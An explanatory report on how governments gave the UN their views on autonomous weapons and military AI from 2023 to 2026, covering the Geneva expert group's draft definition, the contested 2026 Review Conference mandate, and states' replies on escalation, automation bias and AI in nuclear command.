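# What governments tell the United Nations about advanced AI and autonomous weapons

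## How the UN asks governments for their views

The United Nations (UN) regularly asks its 193 member states for written views on a subject. Since 2023 it has asked about artificial intelligence (AI) and about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A government's answer, known as a submission or reply, is usually a few pages long and is not binding. The UN deals with autonomous weapons, other military uses of AI and civilian AI in separate proceedings, so one government's views may be spread across several documents, each answering a different question.

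### From resolution to report

The request on autonomous weapons shows how the procedure works. On 22 December 2023, the General Assembly, in which every UN member state has one vote, adopted resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the two-page resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of member and observer states and to write a "substantive report reflecting the full range of views received", with the views themselves in an annex, in time for its next annual session.

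The question was in the same paragraph of the resolution. Governments were to write about autonomous weapons and, "inter alia", ways to address the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns they raise, and the role of humans in the use of force. The question was loose enough that a government could answer all of it, answer only the part it cared about, or write about something else to do with the weapons.

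On 1 February 2024 the Office for Disarmament Affairs, the part of the UN Secretariat that handles arms control, sent the question to every member and observer state in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. It sent similar letters to regional organisations, civil society groups, scientists, companies and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) includes in its annexes the replies that arrived by the 25 May deadline. The office posted later replies only on its website.

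The 179-page report is dated 1 July 2024, although *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) gives its release date as 6 August. UN staff summarised the states' replies in about 13 pages, mostly without naming who held which view, and the Secretary-General added under two pages of his own conclusions. The replies themselves fill the last 160 pages, and readers have to look there for what a particular government wrote.

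Governments can also reply jointly, which makes the replies harder to count. The annex contains 45 replies from 60 states, including two joint statements with 22 and 14 signatories. Costa Rica and Guatemala signed both and also wrote separately. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. The difference presumably comes from replies that arrived after the cut-off.

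When the UN General Assembly asks for a report of this kind, it also puts the subject on its next agenda, so the consultation normally leads to another decision. In this case that decision was resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which the Assembly passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It provided for two days of informal talks in New York, partly so that states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. 96 states attended the talks in May 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a third resolution, which encouraged further exchanges but scheduled none.

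The UN followed the same steps for military AI in 2025, after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) wrote to international and regional organisations on 12 February and gave them just over eight weeks, until 11 April, to reply. It asked them to keep their submissions short and warned that it might print only executive summaries if too many arrived. All the non-governmental and organisational views together had to fit into 30,000 words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their answers. The UN Secretary-General's resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), is dated 5 June.

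The 2026 consultation on civilian AI was closer to an online survey. It prepared for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual UN meeting. The meeting's two co-chairs asked for contributions in a letter of 18 March, and the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) was one response. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reproduces a question about which outcomes would make the first meeting a success. The form completed by CCG and GNI (2026), two non-governmental respondents, shows that respondents also chose from a list of seven themes and had at most 300 words to explain their choice. The portal had received 1,532 submissions by the 30 April deadline, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Anyone could use it, so governments' answers sit among those of companies, charities and private individuals. A 300-word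 explanation leaves much less room for argument than a reply of several pages, so we can infer less about a government's views from a risk missing from its form.

### The bodies and their rules

The General Assembly decides by vote, so the four states that opposed resolution 78/241 could not stop it, and the Secretary-General still sought everyone's views. The Assembly can also adopt a text without a vote if no state asks for one. Its resolutions on arms come from its First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security and in which all member states sit and vote. The committee debates for several weeks each autumn. According to the UN General Assembly, the 2023 session began with a general debate on disarmament and security, moved on to thematic discussions and ended with action on the draft resolutions. Governments therefore give their views there mainly in speeches, and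 they submit written replies through the Secretariat between sessions.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, or the weapons convention) is a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions under it require consensus. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has met under the convention in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the UN Secretary-General's *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Delegates give speeches in the group and file working papers, which are written proposals from one or more governments and can be as long as a complete draft treaty.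 The sponsors of a working paper choose what it covers, within the group's mandate, rather than answering a questionnaire.

Consensus gives a small minority far more power than it has in the Assembly. When the convention's parties met in November 2026, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, but the 128 participating states agreed only to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). A text from Geneva shows what the most reluctant government would accept, so one has to read the other governments' working papers and speeches to find out what they wanted.

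A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. On AI, though, governments have mostly used the Council as a place to speak. Bruun and colleagues list formal meetings in 2023, 2024 and September 2025. South Korea, which convened the September 2025 meeting, did not seek a decision. The convening government usually circulates a concept note beforehand, which serves roughly the same purpose as the question in a written consultation, except that one government writes it.

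The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, active in 2023 and 2024, was made up of experts who served in a personal capacity. Its recommendations did not need governments' votes or consensus. It gathered comments in writing and in meetings, and its members then wrote their own report. IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the body's recommendations led to the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members also serve in a personal capacity.

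The UN General Assembly set the rules for its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Participants in the Global Dialogue send written submissions beforehand and give speeches at the meeting. They do not vote or negotiate, and the co-chairs write a summary at the end on their own authority. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second, in New York in May 2027, may produce a firmer outcome, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

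### How the question limits the answer

The 2024 request concerned autonomous weapons. The 2025 request, which the Assembly had ordered in December 2024, concerned military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The two subjects only partly overlap. A weapon can be autonomous without AI if a sensor and a fixed rule are enough to trigger it, and much military AI is used outside weapons, to sort intelligence, plan supplies or advise commanders. States answering the 2025 request still brought up autonomy in the use of force, which Bruun and colleagues list among the priorities for future talks.

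Resolution 79/325 limits the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain. Negotiators wrote that limit explicitly into the draft in June 2025, after months of talks, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The scope of each consultation affects which worries governments mention. Suppose a government fears that a private company will build a general-purpose AI system that nobody can stop. The 2024 question was about weapons and the 2025 question was about military applications, so neither gave the government much reason to mention this fear. The 2026 form came closer, with themes on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and on human oversight, but it left out military use. If an army acquired the same system, the subject would fall partly outside each consultation. A government's silence in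 any one of them is therefore weak evidence that it is unconcerned, while an unprompted mention is a much better indication of what it thinks.

The main consultations from 2023 to 2026 were these:

| Date | Consultation | Subject | Governments' contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 2024 and September 2025 | Security Council meetings | AI and international peace and security | Speeches | Meeting records |
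| 2023–2024 | Advisory Body | International governance of AI | Comments in writing and in meetings | Experts' final report, 2024 |
| February–May 2024 | Request under resolution 78/241 | Autonomous weapons | Written replies | Secretary-General's report, July 2024 |
| 2024–2026 | Expert group in Geneva | Autonomous weapons | Working papers and speeches | Elements of a possible instrument |
| February–April 2025 | Request under resolution 79/239 | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | Written replies | Secretary-General's report, June 2025 |
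| 12–13 May 2025 | Informal talks in New York | Autonomous weapons | Speeches | No formal decision |
| March–April 2026 | Call for inputs to the Global Dialogue | Civilian AI | Written submissions | Agenda of the July 2026 meeting |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Informal exchanges in Geneva | Military AI | Speeches | Factual summary for the First Committee |

The June 2026 exchanges were the Assembly's follow-up to the 2025 report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) invited governments to continue discussing the report's conclusions, as well as proposals for rules and next steps.

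### Terms

UN texts often call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In their 2024 replies, states noted that they had no agreed definition. Some used the Red Cross committee's wording, which covers any weapon designed to select and engage targets without the need for human intervention after activation. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. The 2024 and 2025 replies predate that text, so two governments that used the same phrase in them may not have meant the same weapons.

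AI itself has no universally agreed definition either. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* broadly describes AI as systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level thought to require human-like intelligence. The narrower term "advanced AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. Resolutions 78/241 and 79/325 do not contain the terms "advanced AI", "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk", so any government that used one of them in its reply introduced it itself.

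Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In UN documents on military AI, similar phrases often have a narrower meaning. "Loss of human control" there usually refers to the use of force, where a machine picks the target or a commander approves its choice with no time to check it. That can happen with a fairly simple system that any technician could switch off. A search for "control" will find both meanings, so a researcher has to read each passage before counting it as a warning about advanced AI.

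## What governments file with the expert group in Geneva

Governments' proposals to the expert group in Geneva go into negotiations over one shared draft, and any party to the weapons convention can insist on removing them. Governments' replies to the Secretary-General's 2024 request, by contrast, went into an annex as written.

### From working paper to rolling text

Governments submit working papers, alone or jointly, for the group's sessions. The secretariat numbers each paper, assigns it to an agenda item and posts it online. Non-governmental bodies can also submit papers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five papers for the 2026 sessions: one each from Egypt, Türkiye, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Human Flag Association, plus a summary by the group's chair. Governments filed more in earlier years. *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental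 Experts*, a list by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, includes papers by Russia, Austria and Brazil, one by seven European states, and one on bias by Canada and five others.

The group does not vote on these papers. A paper's wording matters only if the chair copies it into his draft or other delegations argue for it in the room. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, merged the proposals into a single draft known as the rolling text. He described the method at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The first version combined what states had proposed at the first session of 2024, between sessions and in earlier years. Delegations then suggested changes to each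 part, and he issued a new version.

The group met formally for ten days a year, and much of the work happened between meetings. The chair used "Friends of the Chair", delegates who helped him look for a compromise on a difficult point. In a paper for the convention's annual meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) credited the rolling text and the Friends with much of the group's progress.

The text had five parts: a description of the weapon, the application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures to comply with the law, and accountability. International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before they attack.

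Every version opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could accept a clause in March and withdraw its agreement in September because it disliked a different clause. Consensus means that no party objects, which gives each of the convention's 128 parties a veto. Before the 2021 review conference, several delegations, particularly India's and Cuba's, objected to the draft report of an earlier chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium. He could issue it only as a personal summary, and the conference had little of substance to build on, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

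### The competing proposals

Many governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war. The second would allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on their targets, area and time of operation. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for this structure and continuing disagreement about which weapons belong in each tier. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable. Some governments would limit the first tier to weapons that are already unlawful, which would add nothing to existing law.

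*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), submitted by Argentina and ten other states, is a proposed treaty text that would become the convention's sixth protocol. Colombia, Palestine and Peru had joined the sponsors by 2023. The sponsors would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Bruun and colleagues think this standard implies that a person must constantly make analytical decisions, which is a demanding test for a weapon that may have to react in seconds.

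The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom based their proposals on existing law. Reaching Critical Will lists their "Principles and Good Practices" among the group's written proposals. The same six governments and Poland followed with draft articles in 2023. These were formatted like a treaty but mostly applied rules that bind armies whatever weapon they use. For instance, they would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and recommend precautions for other autonomous weapons.

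UNIDIR (2023) included papers by Russia and China in its comparison of the proposals. Russia defines an autonomous weapon narrowly, as a fully autonomous unmanned system, other than a munition, that carries out its tasks without any operator. This definition would probably exclude loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then destroy both it and themselves. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes.

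China lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a ban based on this list would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy. Still, China's list comes closer than the other proposals to describing loss of control as people use the term for advanced AI, because it describes a machine that extends its own abilities and that people cannot switch off.

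Pakistan wants a binding instrument and proposed its own in 2023. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement in which Pakistan and 41 other parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. France, Germany and Italy also signed, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom did not. The statement did not specify whether the instrument should be binding, which probably helped attract so many signatures.

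| Proposal | Weapon covered | Prohibition | Human control | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI | Emerging technologies in autonomous weapons | Weapons without meaningful human control | A legal requirement | Binding protocol |
| United States | Lethal systems | What existing law already forbids | Useful guidance, but not a separate legal requirement | Non-binding text |
| Russia | Fully autonomous unmanned systems, except munitions | Nothing beyond existing law | Important, in a form each state chooses | Continued discussion |
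| China | Lethal systems; five features mark the unacceptable ones | Systems with the five features | Missing throughout the task in an unacceptable weapon | Open, subject to consensus |
| Pakistan | Rolling text as the starting point | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Already implicit in the law of war | Binding instrument |

The disagreement over human control is partly about whether existing law requires it. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement and control, while the United States calls them a good way to comply with the law. Pakistan would therefore see a treaty clause requiring human control as a restatement of existing law, while the United States would see it as a change.

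### How the draft changed

Which weapons the definition covers depends partly on whether it includes the verb "identify". The advocacy group Article 36 (2024) reprinted the draft of 26 July 2024, in which an autonomous weapon "after activation, can select and engage a target". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, says the weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

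India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three verbs in the definition. They argued that without "identify" it might cover guided missiles, which they considered outside the group's task. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding "identify" could only narrow the definition. Under the December draft, which kept "identify", a weapon still meets the definition if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

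States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Most wanted to delete it because a machine that injures people or wrecks buildings raises the same problems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's title and mandate. The chair kept the word and, at the ICRC's suggestion, added that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because it can be used without killing anyone.

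In August, the ICRC (2026) said the definition in the July 2026 draft of the group's final report was workable and warned states not to weaken it. The group was still discussing the paragraph containing the definition on 4 September, the last day of its mandate. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded several understandings before the group adopted the paragraph. Under these understandings, the definition applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific targets and the time. A "specific group of targets" means a group those people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

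If a commander sends a drone against a column of vehicles she has identified, at a time she has chosen, the drone falls outside the definition for that attack. The same drone counts as an autonomous weapon if she sends it to destroy whatever tanks it finds in a valley, because she has named only a class of targets and the drone selects which ones to attack.

The prohibitions in the December 2025 text stay close to existing law. They cover autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully, and they forbid attacks on civilians. The text also bans using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This clause is the closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, although the phrase "as required by IHL" ties it to existing law. The text does not ban autonomous weapons that target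 people.

The Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports the ICRC's view that states failed to agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions in the final version and merely confirmed general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the text.

The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to describe human control, and most states accepted it in 2025. The word "context-appropriate" suited European governments, eleven of which had argued in a working paper that the necessary human involvement depends on the circumstances. India and Israel worried that the phrase might require human control at every stage from design to use. The December draft said that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance, but left open whether it is a legal duty.

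By September 2026 the chair and Türkiye were using the phrase "control and human judgment". If the automatic transcripts are accurate, the new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Türkiye added that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

The December draft said states "should" ensure that someone could deactivate an autonomous weapon in a timely manner or that the weapon could disable itself. In the final version, according to 日本時事新聞, states are to make this possible as far as they can. Another December clause said the system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Both clauses deal with loss of control over a single weapon on a mission. The December text does not use the words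 "artificial intelligence" or mention catastrophic risk.

At least one change strengthened the draft. In the December version, states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. By the last evening in September, the paragraph on reviews used "must", judging by Türkiye's objection to the word. Türkiye said it read each "must" as a reminder of duties a state already had. It also wanted it on record that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor a basis for one.

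The chair stopped the official clock that evening so that delegations could finish, which is presumably why press reports date the agreement to 5 September. A few days later he called the outcome "monumental". Austria was much less pleased. It said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that these were the American and Russian delegations. Løvold writes a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but Austria's statement supports his account of late deletions.

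The group recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what to do next. Governments had therefore agreed on a list of elements but not on its purpose.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Parties to the convention hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its main decision was the expert group's next mandate. Three proposals were under consideration beforehand.

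Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a protocol within a year, in 25 days of meetings. They argued in their paper that the remaining disputes should be handled in negotiations and that further discussion would only repeat old arguments. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028.

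The United States proposed a non-binding text in a paper dated 4 November. It argued that states could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and update it more easily as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The group would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031.

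The argument about updating is reasonable for technical guidance on testing or training but weaker for prohibitions, because a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would not need rewriting each time the technology improves.

| | Task | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Negotiate a protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Committee chair | Negotiate a protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
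| United States | Write a non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Elaborate an instrument, legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Supporters of a treaty came to Geneva with the backing of most governments. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

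The count at the conference itself was lower, at 98 states by the mid-point, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, a looser test than the campaign's headline suggests. The difference from 163 is unsurprising because the Assembly has more members than the convention, and the October resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, so a government that prefers voluntary rules could vote for it. By Løvold's count, only about a dozen states supported the seven states' one-year deadline.

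Russia's first objection was about procedure. The week before the review conference, two meetings under the convention's existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and stopped as soon as any party complained of political statements. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Russia's target was the European Union, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. The following Monday, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda as well, and the parties never adopted one.

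Talks on the mandate went ahead anyway, largely in closed meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Schialer's proposal had majority support at the start of the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. The text now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

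On Friday afternoon a new draft included the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later the presumption was removed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

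Delegates told Løvold that the Russian head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Outsiders cannot check that account, but the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate".

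Under the mandate adopted on 21 November, the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version of the final document, the decision leaves the instrument's nature open. The group is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

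### Collapse or path forward

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian reported a collapse. The Agence France-Presse story in the New Indian Express said countries had agreed to "open a path" towards an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty".

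The text gives some support to the hopeful reading. The group's task is now to produce the instrument itself, rather than only elements of one as under the 2023 mandate. It has two years, not the five the United States had wanted. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September, so the group need not start again with the definition. The text explicitly includes a binding protocol among the forms the group may recommend.

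The outcome looks more like a collapse when judged by what most participants had come for. The parties missed António Guterres's 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations. They gave up the commitment to a protocol and the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and one state can still block the group from recommending a protocol in 2028. Russia and the United States would have to change their positions before the new mandate could produce a treaty.

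A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, for example, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Both countries could therefore have let the others negotiate a new protocol and stayed out of it. Their opposition suggests that they care about more than their own obligations, perhaps because a treaty can put pressure on states outside it.

The other governments have ways around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. States could also move the negotiations to the General Assembly, or write a treaty outside the UN as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare such a parallel process even before the conference opened. Russia and the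 United States could not block a treaty negotiated outside the UN, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

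## The 2025 replies on other military uses of AI

Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, was the General Assembly's first on military AI. Until then, states had discussed most of the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and it asked governments about the technology's opportunities as well as its dangers.

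The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs printed replies from 31 states and the European Union in the annex to the Secretary-General's 2025 report. About twice as many states had answered the 2024 request. Fifteen of the 31 are European, counting Russia, nine are Asian and five are Latin American. Egypt is the only African state, so readers can learn little from the annex about what most developing countries think. The annex has no reply from the United States or North Korea, but it has replies from the other seven nuclear-armed states, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Australia replied in August 2025, four months after the deadline.

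### What armed forces use AI for

A decision support system analyses data and suggests a course of action to a commander, sometimes including whom or what to attack. If a person approves each attack, the system is not an autonomous weapon, even if that person has only seconds to consider the suggestion. Japan's defence ministry lists detecting and identifying targets first among seven fields for AI. El Salvador was wary of this use and saw benefits mainly in administrative work unrelated to finding targets or using force.

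France gave Oreille d'or ("golden ear") as an example of AI in intelligence analysis. It sifts large amounts of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the signals that matter. In logistics, Norway expects AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance.

Cyber attackers and defenders use similar tools. Austria pointed out that AI already helps detect intrusions, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people with little programming skill write malicious software. Norway worried about cyber defences that respond automatically, because a mistaken response could quickly escalate a conflict.

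AI could analyse early-warning data in nuclear command well before anyone considers a launch. Pakistan feared that a malfunction in such a system, or an enemy's manipulation of its data, could start a war.

Governments considered some of these uses more dangerous than others. Switzerland wanted the closest scrutiny for systems that select targets or support decisions that may kill people, and a case-by-case risk assessment for logistics. Egypt wanted talks to concentrate on command and target selection because it considered intelligence and surveillance less disruptive. That view is debatable, since targeting software depends on the intelligence it receives.

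### Benefits and dangers

More than half of the governments wrote that AI could protect civilians or help armed forces comply with the law of war. According to the Netherlands, software that finds patterns in large volumes of data can give commanders a fuller picture of the civilians around a target, so they are less likely to misidentify people. The Netherlands added that investigators can later use similar software to establish who caused civilian deaths. South Korea is testing AI at its peacekeepers' camp in South Sudan, and suggested that nuclear inspectors could use AI to find anomalies in their data.

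Russia argued that AI-based weapons can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, or their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Such beliefs can also prevent harm, for example when an operator refuses to carry out an unlawful attack. Pakistan, by contrast, feared that handing life-and-death decisions to machines would leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning.

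Many governments worried about escalation. Military planners describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. AI speeds up this loop, which helps in battle but leaves less time to notice a mistake. Switzerland gave the example of software that monitors a rival army and misclassifies routine troop movements as hostile, leading the state using it to strike first. The United Kingdom said AI-driven operations can be so opaque that it becomes hard to judge an adversary's intentions.

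Austria and South Korea wrote that better analysis could also calm a crisis. Both effects are plausible. Fast analysis helps a leader who receives an accurate warning, but it can be disastrous if the warning is false and there is no time to check it. The Dutch and EU passages on escalation are almost identical, so they should not count as independent assessments.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Pakistan warned that commanders might ignore their own intuition or caution and then blame the software if something went wrong. Switzerland said a commander who received an unexplained recommendation might either follow it blindly or lose critical time questioning it. Several governments, including France and Russia, proposed training as a remedy, though it can only teach operators when to doubt the system and doesn't give them more time to do so.

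Biased data can also lead software to misidentify people. Serbia feared that the software might mistake civilians for targets or threaten ethnic or national groups, and Greece mentioned biases of gender, age, race and disability. Switzerland described a bias that comes from legal choices, since a state might build a broad definition of a lawful target or a high tolerance for civilian deaths into its software. Those choices would affect attacks wherever the state used the software, whereas one permissive officer affects a limited number.

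Governments also feared that military AI would spread to armed groups. Austria, Germany and the Netherlands warned that AI could help these groups with weapons of mass destruction. Germany said that large language models could pass on knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that people could combine synthetic biology with AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to design harmful proteins that escape detection.

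Egypt and Indonesia shared the concern about armed groups, but Egypt opposed "discriminatory export controls" and Indonesia opposed conditions that would restrict developing countries' access to AI. None of the replies explains in any detail how to keep a general-purpose technology from armed groups while making it available to every state.

Lithuania argued instead that excessive limits would weaken the states that obeyed them if "irresponsible States" refused to accept any. Finland noted that a technological edge can make up for smaller numbers, which helps explain why a small country with a large neighbour would be reluctant to give up that edge.

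### Nuclear command

Eleven of the 31 states discussed AI in the control of nuclear weapons. Of the seven nuclear-armed states in the annex, only Pakistan and the United Kingdom did so. The United Kingdom promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times". The other five, China, France, India, Israel and Russia, did not mention nuclear weapons, although the UN's question was broad enough to include them.

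Some of these governments had stated a position elsewhere. Japan recalled that the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised at the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Chile and South Korea used almost the same wording in their replies. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

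The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the 2024 understanding. A president who personally ordered a launch because of a false alarm produced by AI would still comply with the 2024 understanding. The Arms Control Association article calls this the less understood danger, because AI across the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

Pakistan made the most developed argument on the subject. It wrote that nuclear deterrence depends on human rationality and political judgement, and that AI could weaken both. It added that AI-assisted surveillance might convince a state that it could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. It argued that even AI in conventional weapons could be dangerous in a region with nuclear-armed rivals, because automated responses would make a crisis harder to contain.

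Pakistan wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to take up the matter. Its proposals included:

- a commitment not to replace human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data or to target nuclear command systems;
- limits on AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes.

Pakistan had proposed adding military AI to the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament in 2023. It valued the Conference's consensus rule because the rule protects every member's vital interests, although it also gives each member a veto.

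Indonesia described the "existential risks" of nuclear weapons and argued that AI in nuclear command systems would make those risks worse. In his conclusions, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use.

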